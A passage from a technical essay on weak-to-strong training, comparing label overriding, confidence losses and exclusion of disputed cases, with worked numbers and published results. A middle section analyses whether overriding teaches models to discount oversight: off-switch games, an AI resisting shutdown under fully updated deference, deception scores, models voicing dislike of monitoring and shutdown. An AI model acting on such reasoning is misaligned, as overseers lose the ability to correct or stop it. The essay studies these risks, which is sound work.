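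| Targets | Wrong targets | Of these, the student's own errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak labels | 200 | 40 |
| Full overriding | 100 | 100 |
| Selective, with informative confidence | 80 | 50 |
| Selective, with uninformative confidence | 136 | 78 |

The last column matters because some wrong targets do more harm than others. In synthetic tests, Burns and colleagues found that students filter out random errors but keep errors they can easily predict. A student's own errors are the easiest for it to reproduce because it already makes them. If the supervisor's errors were mostly random, a student trained on the 200 wrong labels might be more accurate than one trained on the 100 wrong targets that remain after overriding.

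The 60 discarded labels were also the only ones that could have corrected the student. After full overriding, every target matches the student's existing prediction, so training does little except make it more confident. It started at 90% accuracy and will probably stay near there. That would still be a good result if the weak labels would have lowered its accuracy to 85%, but a developer could get the same accuracy by not training the student at all.

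The confidence loss avoids this extreme, because the weak labels shape the student during the warm-up and keep some weight afterwards. EleutherAI tried methods that came closer to overriding the weak labels entirely. In one, it trained a student on weak labels, used that student to relabel the training data, and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Doing this twice did not consistently improve results. EleutherAI suggests that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever pattern is most prominent to it, even one unrelated to the task. In another method, EleutherAI trained a probe on the strong model's activations and the weak labels, then replaced those labels with the probe's predictions. This did badly on many datasets and only occasionally beat ordinary training.

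### When overriding loses

On yes/no questions, full overriding results in fewer wrong targets only if the student is right in more than half of the disputes. In the running example, the student is right in 160 of 220, or 73%. A student less accurate than its supervisor would be right in fewer than half.

Something like this may have happened on BoolQ. The GPT-2 supervisor was right only 64.9% of the time. The student reached 65.9% with plain fine-tuning but 62.2% with the confidence loss, below its supervisor's accuracy. The same model reached 89.9% with correct labels, so it could learn the task. The confidence loss probably reinforced answers that were still poor at the end of the warm-up. With the better supervisor, which was right 78.9% of the time, the confidence loss raised the student's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%.

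The student can also be right in most disputes overall but wrong in most disputes of one kind. Suppose 50 of the 220 disputes concern security flaws, which the reviewer knows well, and the student is right in only 5 of them. It is then right in 155 of the other 170, so overriding the reviewer still looks worthwhile overall. But doing so teaches the student to pass 45 insecure programs more confidently than before.

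Without correct answers, a developer can't tell whether overriding is helping. A second set of 1,000 cases could have the same 780 agreements and 220 disputes, but with the supervisor right in 160 disputes and the student in 60. The developer would see the same labels, the same student answers and possibly the same confidence. Yet full overriding would cut the wrong targets from 200 to 100 in the first set and raise them from 100 to 200 in the second. Measuring the student's agreement with the supervisor after training doesn't resolve this, because agreement falls both when the student stops copying errors and when it starts ignoring good labels. Li and Cai's proof about two imaginary worlds shows the same problem for linear students.

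The published methods all used correct answers at some stage. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct answers many times while developing their methods. They list estimating a student's error without labels as an open problem. Lang, Huang and Li needed correct answers to train the classifier. EleutherAI concludes that developers would need a validation set from a source more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

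Such a set could be small if the developer only needed to know whether overriding helps on average. With correct answers for 50 randomly chosen disputes from the running example, the developer could expect to find the student right in about 36, which would suggest that it is right in roughly 60% to 85% of all disputes. But only about 11 of the 50 would concern security flaws, and the student's poor record on those would be easy to miss in the total.

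## Whether overriding labels teaches a model to discount oversight

Overriding can raise accuracy and still do harm, if it also teaches the student that people's judgements don't count. The argument that it does so has three premises:

1. Overriding rewards the student for trusting its own answer over its supervisor's.
2. The habit spreads from factual labels to instructions and corrections.
3. The student cannot tell a mistaken label from a value judgement it merely dislikes.

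If all three hold, a student that learned to keep calling the date-parsing program "correct" might later merge a program after the reviewer had told it not to. A sycophantic student makes the opposite mistake and gives in when it should not.

### What overriding rewards

In most weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's label affects only the training target and never appears in the student's input. Overriding a label from "buggy" to "correct" makes the student more likely to call such programs correct. But nothing in the example shows that a reviewer disagreed, so it is hard to see how the student could learn from it to ignore reviewers.

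The premise is much stronger when the prompt includes the supervisor's opinion. Suppose each of the 1,000 programs in the running example comes with the reviewer's verdict. In the 220 disputes, the verdict always matches the weak label, matches the correct answer 60 times, and never matches the training target after full overriding. A student trained on the correct answers would learn to give the verdict some weight, but one trained after full overriding would learn that whenever it disagrees with the reviewer, the reviewer is wrong.

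Even when the prompt omits the verdict, overriding labels makes the student more confident, including in some wrong answers. This is milder than learning to distrust people, but an overconfident rational agent has less reason to accept correction.

### Labels as evidence and labels as decisions

Suppose a reviewer marks "17 × 24 = 408" as wrong. The label is evidence about a fact, and here it is bad evidence because the answer is right. The reviewer does not decide what the product is, so replacing the label takes no decision away from anyone.

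Suppose the student proposes to delete a folder of old log files and the reviewer's label is "do not do this". The student rates the deletion as safe and the label as overcautious. If the reviewer means that the files are still needed, the label is a factual claim and may be false. But the reviewer may instead mean that an AI should not delete files without asking. In that case the label is a decision, and it still applies even if the student is right about the files. A reviewer can still get such a label wrong, for instance by misreading the employer's policy, but the student's opinion that the policy is too strict is not evidence of such a mistake.

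The student in the running example is right in 73% of disputes, which is a reason to override factual labels. There is no comparable figure for decisions, because the only standard for judging them is what the people in charge want.

The third premise is too strong as stated. A language model can usually tell a sum from a prohibition by reading it, but the confidence loss applies the same formula to both. A developer could sort the labels first and override only the factual ones, but many labels mix factual judgments with prohibitions. "Unsafe" on a medical answer may mean that the dose is wrong, or that the company doesn't want its assistant to recommend doses. Reviewers would have to record which they meant.

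### When deferring pays

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues work out when a rational machine would let a person overrule it. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot is built to maximise U, the action's value to the person, but is uncertain what U is.

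| Robot's choice | Person switches it off | Person allows the action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waits | 0 | U |
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

If the person allows the action exactly when U is at least zero, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

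But people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If the person makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, then deferring yields

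0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

Deferring is therefore better only while e is below 0.3, the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. The more confident the robot is, the lower the human's error rate must be for deferring to be better.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring pays while e is below |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
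| 0.7 | 4 | 7 − 10e | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

This is fine if the confidence is justified. But suppose training raises the robot's estimate to 0.9 while the true probability remains 0.7, and the person errs 20% of the time. Deferring would actually yield 5 and acting 4, but the robot calculates 7 for deferring and 8 for acting, so it acts. The confidence loss could cause this error because it pushes weak leanings toward certainty.

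Whether a robot should defer to a person also depends on the stakes. If a good outcome is worth +10 and a bad one −100, a robot that is 95% sure of a good outcome should still defer to a person who is wrong up to about 34% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

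σ² · s − |μ| · c

Here, s measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain, and less when the person is less discerning. Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then becomes less useful. In the simulations, the loss in usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

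### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small rate of human error can remove a robot's reason to defer. In his example, a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Deferring is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, but less than 40 if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. The threshold is so low because the robot expects a wrong booking to do little harm and a missed one to lose a lot of value.

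Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. A robot that hears a person's answer and then chooses for itself can never expect to do worse than one that doesn't ask. In the +10 and −10 example, if the person is wrong 40% of the time, a "no" lowers the probability that the action is good only from 0.70 to about 0.61, so the robot would consider the objection and still go ahead. A student should treat a weak supervisor's label this way in the multiplication example, but in the log-file example that would amount to ignoring the reviewer.

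According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), when an AI and a human may see different things, a rational AI always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less-informed one. A weak supervisor is often less informed than the student about facts but usually better informed about what the supervisor wants. The same student could therefore have good reason to reject the label on the multiplication and accept the one on the log files.

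An overcautious supervisor makes this harder. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI of this type shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. The proof doesn't cover a reviewer who forbids harmless actions, though a developer may still want the model to obey that reviewer.

### Missing knowledge and faulty goals

The best theoretical case for overriding is *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which studies a robot that receives an order at each step and can choose whether to follow it. If the robot infers what the person wants from all the orders so far, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better when the person makes mistakes. It gains this advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

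The result assumes that the robot's model covers everything the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked some relevant features obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but designers should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

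They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, looks for preferences that would make the order the best choice. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing a feature, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. A developer could treat disputes in a similar way. If a student repeatedly disagrees with a competent reviewer about security flaws, it may be missing something the reviewer knows.

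The robot's goals may also be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an example in which a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function 10% of the time. In half of those cases, the robot ignores an instruction to shut down and causes a loss of 50. The average loss of 2.5 per game exceeds the maximum possible gain of 2, so no human strategy yields a gain on average. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown instruction, the person can gain 0.9 on average, but this protection fails if the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the shutdown works. Carey argues that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on as few assumptions as possible. This is a reason for developers who override labels never to override instructions to stop.

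### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needs and then decide. In the +10 and −10 example, suppose the robot could find out for itself whether the action is good, but doing so reduced its payoff by k. It would then act only if the action was good, and its average payoff would be 7 − k. This is better than deferring whenever k is less than 10e. If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot would investigate rather than defer whenever k is less than 1.

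Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, generalises the objection. An AI that defers because it is uncertain has no reason to keep deferring once it has learned all it can. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can learn and act later.

The objection matters only if the AI would end up with the wrong goal. Arbital grants that designers could let the AI proceed if they could specify a starting uncertainty that reliably led it to what people want, but says nobody knows how to do this. An AI can be uncertain about the wrong things. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a popular account of the dispute, gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it would never doubt that it should make paperclips.

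A student trained on a great deal of human writing may rate its own judgment of what reviewers want above any single reviewer's. Its uncertainty would then give it little reason to accept that reviewer's decision. So a developer who wants the student to accept corrections even when it is confident needs to give it some other reason.

These games show what a rational agent would have reason to do, but language models may not act that way. Neth notes that nothing in the architecture of current models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether overriding labels changes how a model responds to people.

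### Whether the habit spreads

The closest evidence comes from research on reducing sycophancy, which also trains or steers models to hold their ground. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish giving in to unsupported pushback from changing an answer because the pushback contains useful evidence. They tested both training methods and methods applied when the model is in use. Reducing unsupported changes often reduced justified ones too, even when they optimised both for resisting unsupported pushback and for responding to useful evidence.

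*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar pattern in two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5 went along with a user's suggestion less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also changed its answer less often when a more credible source made the suggestion, including when the change was warranted (27% against 98%). The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what caused this resistance to correction. Open-weight models showed the same pattern.

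The effect may depend on how much a model can write before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites a finding that steering a model's activations away from sycophancy also makes it agree less with users who are right. In the paper's own experiments, steering also made the model less likely to correct itself after a justified challenge, and the size of this effect varied with the permitted length of the reply.

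This makes it plausible that a student that learns to reject bad corrections will also reject some good ones. But all three studies concern answers to questions, where refusing a sound correction is a failure to use evidence. A model that deletes the log files after a reviewer has said no is instead refusing to accept a decision.

Other experiments show that narrow training can have wide effects. The sycophancy that Gemma 2B learned from one kind of mathematical problem, for instance, spread to other tasks. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on claims of being conscious. The models then said they disliked having their reasoning monitored, were sad about being shut down and wanted autonomy, none of which appeared in the training text. They remained cooperative on practical tasks, so a change in a model's statements about oversight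 need not change its behaviour. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models. Labels on computer programs are not about the model itself, so they seem less likely to have this effect.

### Strong students with conflicting goals

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied where a strong student fails when a second goal competes with its supervisor's. The supervisor's labels on 4,000 pairs of responses taught the student to prefer harmless responses. In one version, an added penalty pushed the student further toward the harmful response whenever it already favored that response. In the other, the student also trained on 4,000 examples of helpfulness.

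They then counted the test cases that the student got right without the second goal and wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of those cases that the strong model knew and the weak one did not. A model counted as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. In the reward-modelling tests, which used GPT-2 and OPT models, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest supervisor. The scores rose with the gap in ability between the two models.

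The score could rise partly because stronger students know more that their supervisor doesn't. Yang and colleagues checked this for one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the number of cases where the student knew something the supervisor didn't. They take this as a sign that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

A simpler explanation fits the version with the added penalty. If the weak label gives the harmless response a probability w, and the penalty has a weight of 0.5, then a student that leans toward the harmful response settles at a probability of w/1.5 for the harmless one. With w = 0.7 that is 0.47, which is below one half, so the student keeps its harmful answer. Only a label above 0.75 can switch it to the harmless response, at least when the example is considered alone. The penalty can therefore override the label where the supervisor is unsure, without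 the student knowing anything about what the supervisor knows.

The pattern also appeared with other confidence thresholds and in preference training, where the labels carried no probabilities. In preference training, the supervisor probably gives more wrong labels when its confidence is low, which would again weaken its influence on those cases. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not lower the score, perhaps because it left the student with no supervision on cases outside the supervisor's knowledge. Having the weak model train an intermediate model, which then trained the strong one, helped somewhat.

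Yang and colleagues did not test a confidence loss or measure whether students accept corrections. But their penalty resembles a confidence loss that works in only one direction, because it reinforces the student's answer when that answer is harmful. If a student has a bad preference, overriding the supervisor's labels could strengthen that preference most where the supervisor is least able to notice it.

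### Disagreeing without resisting

A developer can try to prevent the spread with an explicit rule. *SIGMA* (2026), a research paper on training models from a written specification, includes a rule against undermining legitimate human oversight, even when the model is confident in its own reasoning. The stated reason is that training may have given the model mistaken beliefs or flawed values that it is unaware of. The specification comes from an experiment and is not a company's published policy.

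This gives the model a reason to accept correction even when it is certain. It is close to the proposal on Arbital for a system that treats its own conclusions as possibly flawed even after considering all the evidence.

The rule against undermining oversight still allows a student to disagree with its reviewer. The student could keep answering that 17 × 24 is 408, whatever the reviewer's label. It could also tell the reviewer that the log files are safe to delete, but if the reviewer objected, it could not delete them or move them where the reviewer wouldn't look. Training a student to override factual labels is compatible with this rule in principle, but the extra confidence it gains might weaken its commitment to the rule in practice.

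### An experiment that would test the argument

No published experiment appears to test whether a confidence loss changes how a model responds to instructions or corrections. Researchers usually compare weak-to-strong methods by accuracy, or by measures such as PGR and the recovery score that Uzunoğlu and colleagues use.

A direct test would start with a model that already follows instructions, since a base model has little deference to lose. The developer would train four copies on the same factual questions, using plain weak labels, weak labels with a confidence loss, full overriding and correct answers. A second set of four would see the supervisor's opinion in every prompt. All eight would then face situations that were absent from training:

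| Situation | Good response | Sign of discounted oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A person corrects a wrong answer and gives evidence | Changes the answer | Keeps the answer |
| A person disputes a right answer without evidence | Keeps the answer | None, since keeping it is correct |
| A person forbids an action that the model rates as safe | Complies, with or without an objection | Acts anyway or finds a way around the ban |
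| A person stops a task partway through | Stops | Continues |

The comparison should use copies with similar accuracy, because a more accurate student should reject factual objections more often. The most informative result would be the difference between the confidence-loss copy and the copy trained on correct answers in the last two situations. If the confidence-loss copy disobeyed more often, that would support the argument. If this happened only when the prompts had included the supervisor's opinion, developers could avoid much of the harm by leaving that opinion out.

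To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a small effect, such as a rise in disobedience from 2% to 4%, the developer would need about 1,140 trials per copy. They would also need several training runs of each kind, because two runs of the same method can produce models that behave differently.

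## Excluding disputed cases from training

A developer who trusts neither side of a dispute can drop the case from the training set. In the running example, this removes 220 of the 1,000 cases. Of the 780 that remain, 40 have wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 5.1%. The reviewer's label on the date-parsing program is among those removed, so training no longer penalises the student for rating that program as correct.

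Exclusion is also milder than overriding. In the 60 disputes where the supervisor is right, full overriding trains the student toward its own wrong answer. Exclusion removes all disputed cases from training, so no example rewards the student for contradicting the supervisor.

Excluding disputed cases also removes the simulator's advantage. On all 1,000 labels, the simulator beat the best-calibrated honest student by 0.476 nats per case. On the 780 agreed cases, a student that states its own view at 95% confidence matches every label, so its loss is 0.05 nats per case, the same as the simulator's. More agreed cases would not change this, so a learner that began by favouring honest answers could keep favouring them.

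### Imitation still fits the remaining labels

The direct translator and the human simulator have equal loss on the remaining cases, so those cases don't favour the direct translator either. The two differ only on the kind of case the developer dropped, and how the student handles such a case after training depends on its pre-training and on which solution is easier to learn. If every prompt included the reviewer's verdict, the verdict would match all 780 labels, and a student could still get a perfect score by repeating it.

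*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods without correct labels for a task find the truth or some more noticeable feature. Some methods used no labels. Others, such as a probe trained on statements that compare two numbers, used correct labels from an easier task.

In one test, a model had to identify which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. When Canavan and colleagues added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added extra punctuation to a random solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. The researchers suspect that a character's agreement is more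 noticeable to the model than these other changes.

Another test used political statements that had one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, the answers from almost every method matched political leaning better than accuracy. Only combinations of many probes of one type avoided this. The number-comparison probe failed too, although all its training labels were correct.

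Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes, not fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so the sizes of the effects they found may not carry over. But a developer who excludes disputed cases, like one who trains only on easy statements, may have labels that are almost entirely correct and still fit several rules that would give different answers on harder cases.

### Errors that supervisor and student share

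The 40 wrong labels that remain are errors both models make, so they are never disputed. Their number depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. In every scenario in the table below, the supervisor is right on 800 cases and the student on 900.

| Overlap between their errors | Disputes dropped | Cases kept | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No more than chance | 260 | 740 | 20 (2.7%) |
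| As in the running example | 220 | 780 | 40 (5.1%) |
| Almost complete | 120 | 880 | 90 (10.2%) |

When the weak supervisor and the strong model make almost all the same errors, the developer drops the fewest cases and ends up with the worst labels. A low rate of disputes therefore doesn't show that the labels are good. Two models that learned from similar text may well share many misconceptions.

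Training on the shared errors also penalizes a student for correcting them. A student that answered all 780 cases correctly would match only 740 labels and have a loss of 0.20 nats per case, compared with 0.05 for a student that kept the errors.

The fall from 20% to 5.1% may also exaggerate the benefit. Li and Cai write that their linear students inherit the errors they can represent and may filter out the rest. The student here can represent the 40 shared errors, since it already makes them. But many of the 160 wrong labels that exclusion removes may be careless slips that the student would have filtered out anyway. Exclusion helps much more if most of the 160 come from a consistent mistake, such as the reviewer's distrust of an unfamiliar idiom.

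### Labels that would have corrected the student

Exclusion also removes the 60 correct labels that contradict the student. These are the only labels that could have corrected it directly, because every remaining label matches an answer the student already gives.

With the logistic penalty, an example's pull on the student's score is one minus the probability the student assigns to the supervisor's label. If the student is 95% confident in its own answers, the pull is 0.05 on an agreed case and 0.95 on a disputed one. The total pull is 39 from the 780 agreed cases and 209 from the 220 disputed ones, so excluding the disputed cases removes about 84% of the initial pull. Training on the remaining cases mostly makes the student more confident in the answers it already gives, including the 40 errors it shares with the supervisor.

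A student trained without the disputed cases can still improve if it knows more than its first answers show. But if those answers fall far short of what it knows, excluding disputed cases can remove nearly all the training data. In the chess tests by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the untrained models scored 0%, often because they failed to produce a valid move. If the developer had treated those outputs as the models' own views, every correct label would have counted as disputed.

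A compromise is to drop only the disputes in which the student is confident. A developer could pick these with a classifier like that of Lang, Huang and Li, which predicts whether the student can answer a question. Suppose the classifier selects 140 of the 220 disputes, as in the earlier example of selective overriding. The student is right in 130 of them if its confidence is informative and in about 102 if it is not.

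| Treatment | Cases kept | Wrong labels kept | Correcting labels kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No exclusion | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 60 |
| All disputes dropped | 780 | 40 (5.1%) | 0 |
| Confident disputes dropped, informative confidence | 860 | 70 (8.1%) | 50 |
| Confident disputes dropped, uninformative confidence | 860 | 98 (11.4%) | 22 |

If the student's confidence is informative, the developer keeps 50 of the 60 labels that could teach the student something, but accepts 30 more wrong labels than under full exclusion. Training on those 30 labels would still penalise the student for being right, though it was unsure of those answers.

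### The student's influence on its own training data

When disputed cases are excluded, a label stays in the training set only if the student agrees with it. The student's disagreement is enough to remove any label, so exclusion isn't neutral, even though it chooses neither answer.

In the earlier example of security flaws, the student is right in only 5 of 50 disputes. Excluding the disputes removes the reviewer's 45 correct labels, and the student keeps passing insecure programs. The two models agree on every case left in the training set, but only because the developer removed the cases where they disagreed.

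Excluding disputed cases gives the student a veto, which matters even more for labels that express decisions. If a reviewer forbids an AI to delete log files without asking and the student considers the deletion safe, exclusion removes the prohibition from the training set, leaving only prohibitions the student would have followed anyway. This overrides the reviewer's decision without anyone choosing to reject it. A developer could reduce the problem by exempting decisions from exclusion and counting excluded cases by subject.

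Exclusion can also unbalance the labels. If a student rates almost every program as secure, nearly all the remaining security labels will be "secure". Canavan and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to separate malicious command sequences from safe ones. They scored each method by how often it rated a safe sequence above a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. The imbalance did not affect the probe trained on number comparisons, which scored 0.87 with the larger of two models but only 0.67 with the smaller.

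### Filters based on the supervisor's confidence

Few published methods drop training cases because the student and supervisor disagree. Most estimate a label's quality from the supervisor alone, so their results are only indirect evidence about excluding disputed cases.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried the simplest version, confidence thresholding. For each possible answer, they kept only the 5–20% of labels about which the supervisor was most confident. The supervisors were typically well calibrated, so these labels should have been more accurate than the rest. But the method helped only when the labels were very bad, for instance 60% accurate. On both language tasks and chess, it had stopped being useful by the time accuracy reached about 70–80%, a range that includes the supervisor in the running example, which is right 80% of the time.

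Confidence thresholding keeps a supervisor's confident mistakes, such as those of a reviewer who rejects an idiom without hesitation. Exclusion would remove these mistakes if the student judged those cases correctly. Exclusion never removes an error the student shares, but confidence thresholding can if the supervisor was unsure of the label.

### Learned filters

Uzunoğlu and colleagues had much better results with their trust functions, which score each label using the supervisor's internal activations. Each function is a small neural network trained on questions with known answers. For multiple-choice questions, they trained it on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and then used it to score the supervisor's labels on five other question sets.

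One experiment compared students trained on the highest-scoring labels with students trained on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels. Another kept only questions on which two weak supervisors agreed. The table shows each method's recovery, which is its improvement as a share of the improvement from training on correct labels. The supervisor was the smallest model in each family.

| Student | Random selection | Two supervisors agree | Learned filter |
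|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo2 1B | 90.8% | 93.8% | 113.9% |
| OLMo2 7B | 48.3% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| OLMo2 13B | 12.2% | 39.2% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 71.0% | 76.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.0% | 87.7% | 103.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.6% | 60.5% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.3% | 70.9% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.8% | 75.0% | 101.3% |

The learned filter recovered 93–114% of the improvement. In five of the eight cases, the difference from correct labels was not statistically significant, and in one the filtered labels did significantly better. On OpenBookQA, the largest OLMo student scored 65.4% before training. Training on random weak labels lowered this to 54.2%, while training on the filtered labels raised it to 78.8%.

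Training only on cases where two supervisors agreed worked better than random selection for five students but worse for the three largest Qwen3 students. Much of the shortfall came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, where the Qwen3 4B student recovered 24% with this method and 87% with random selection. On the easier questions from the same collection, selecting by agreement matched or beat random selection for all three students. A likely explanation is that two weak models mostly agree on easy questions, so the method left out what the stronger students most needed to learn. Selecting cases where a supervisor agrees with a more capable student, rather than with another supervisor, might work better.

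The filter's success on these questions may not be typical. On three of the five sets, it scored the right label above the wrong one more than 99% of the time. This could mean that some questions from those sets, or close variants, were among the roughly 100,000 it had trained on. On the other two sets, the figures were 78% and 69% with the OLMo supervisor. The filter's advantage was smaller on SciQ, one of those two sets, where the largest Qwen3 student recovered 64.5%, compared with 54.8% for random selection.

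In chess, the Qwen3 supervisor found the best move in only 6.9% of test puzzles, but the filter selected a set of its labels that was 95% correct. The largest Qwen3 student reached 44.1% after training on that set, compared with 38.1% for a random sample of the supervisor's labels and 39.9% for correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles. Correcting the remaining wrong labels lowered the result slightly, to 43.6%. The choice of puzzles therefore mattered more than the last few label errors. The filter also chose easier puzzles, but this doesn't explain the largest student's gain, because that student scored only 35.9% after training on the supervisor's labels for randomly chosen puzzles of similar difficulty. The two larger OLMo students gained less from the filter and scored well below what they achieved with correct labels.

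### How many correct labels a filter needs

A learned filter needs correct labels from a related task. In the chess tests, it ranked a right label above a wrong one 76% of the time after training on 100 labelled puzzles, 84% after 1,000 and 96% after 50,000. A filter trained on chess and then applied to multiple-choice questions did so only 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

A developer also has to decide how many labels to keep. For the multiple-choice tests, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many labels as the weak supervisor had gotten right, up to 2,000. They used the answer key only to set this number, not to choose individual labels. A developer without an answer key would not know how many labels were correct.

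They propose choosing a cut-off from a small sample of correct labels for the task itself. If a cut-off keeps n of the sampled cases and a share r of those have wrong labels, then the true error rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

r + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

In the chess example, the developer wants an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, so δ = 0.1. The chosen cut-off kept about 474 of 3,000 sampled puzzles. The square root is then 0.049, so at most about 5% of the kept labels in the sample could be wrong. On new puzzles, the cut-off kept 16.1%, and the error rate stayed below 10%.

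The formula is valid for one cut-off chosen in advance, but they tried 3,000. With a standard correction for this, the square root alone exceeds 0.10 at that sample size, so no cut-off passes. They suggest trying fewer cut-offs or checking the chosen one on separate data. Either way, the developer needs correct labels from the task the weak supervisor was supposed to label.

### The loss of hard cases

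Stricter filtering usually leaves easier cases, because a weak supervisor does best on those. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* studies this trade-off with mathematics problems. The supervisor answers each problem ten times with step-by-step reasoning, and its most common answer becomes the label. The problem stays in the training set only if that answer appears often enough, for example in at least seven of the ten attempts.

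Filtering helped a great deal at first. With an eight-billion-parameter supervisor and a 70-billion-parameter student from the Llama 3 family, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 75.2% to 80.3%, almost the same as with correct labels. Raising the threshold further made the labels more accurate but eventually made the student worse. A DeepSeek student on harder problems showed the decline most clearly:

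| Minimum agreement among the ten answers | Student's accuracy on 500 problems |
|---|---:|
| No filter | 16.8% |
| 30% | 21.2% |
| 40% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 17.6% |

On a larger test of 5,000 problems, accuracy also fell with each higher threshold, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. The best threshold was 30% for this student and 70% for the Llama student. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* leaves open how to choose a threshold automatically.

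The paper attributes the decline to the kinds of problems that filtering removed. As the thresholds got stricter, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Stricter thresholds also leave fewer problems, which could account for part of the decline. The trained student then answered the dropped problems. Adding back only its consistent answers raised the Llama student's accuracy by another 0.7 to 1.9 points, but adding back all of its answers gave no improvement and sometimes did harm.

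To separate the effect of losing hard cases from the effect of label errors, Burns and colleagues used only correct labels and varied only the difficulty of the training cases. They call this setup easy-to-hard generalization. For the language tasks, they defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it, and kept the number of training questions fixed. Including harder questions generally improved the student, but large models trained only on easy questions often still did well.

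In chess, models trained only on easy puzzles improved on average, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. A student trained on easy cases can therefore raise its average score without improving on the cases where the supervisor most needs help.

Excluding disputed cases would probably have a similar effect, since hard cases are more likely to be disputed. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 programs in the running example are hard and account for 150 of the 220 disputes. Exclusion leaves 780 programs, of which 150 are hard, so the share of hard programs falls from 30% to 19%. But some disputes arise because the reviewer made a careless mistake on an easy program, and excluding those programs does little harm.

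### Agreement and disagreement as signs of label noise

Using a model's own predictions to find bad labels predates weak-to-strong training. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) trace one version, the small-loss trick, to research from 2018. The developer ranks examples by how far the label is from the model's prediction and drops those with the largest gap. If about 20% of the labels are wrong, the developer drops about 20% of the examples. This works when models fit correct labels before wrong ones, because a large gap early in training then suggests an error.

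In the running example, dropping every disputed label would remove 160 of the 200 wrong labels, along with 60 correct ones. The method also requires an estimate of how many labels are wrong. In ordinary noisy-label problems, experts can relabel a small sample to get this estimate. Liu and Alahi point out that this is harder when no supervisor knows enough to relabel the sample.

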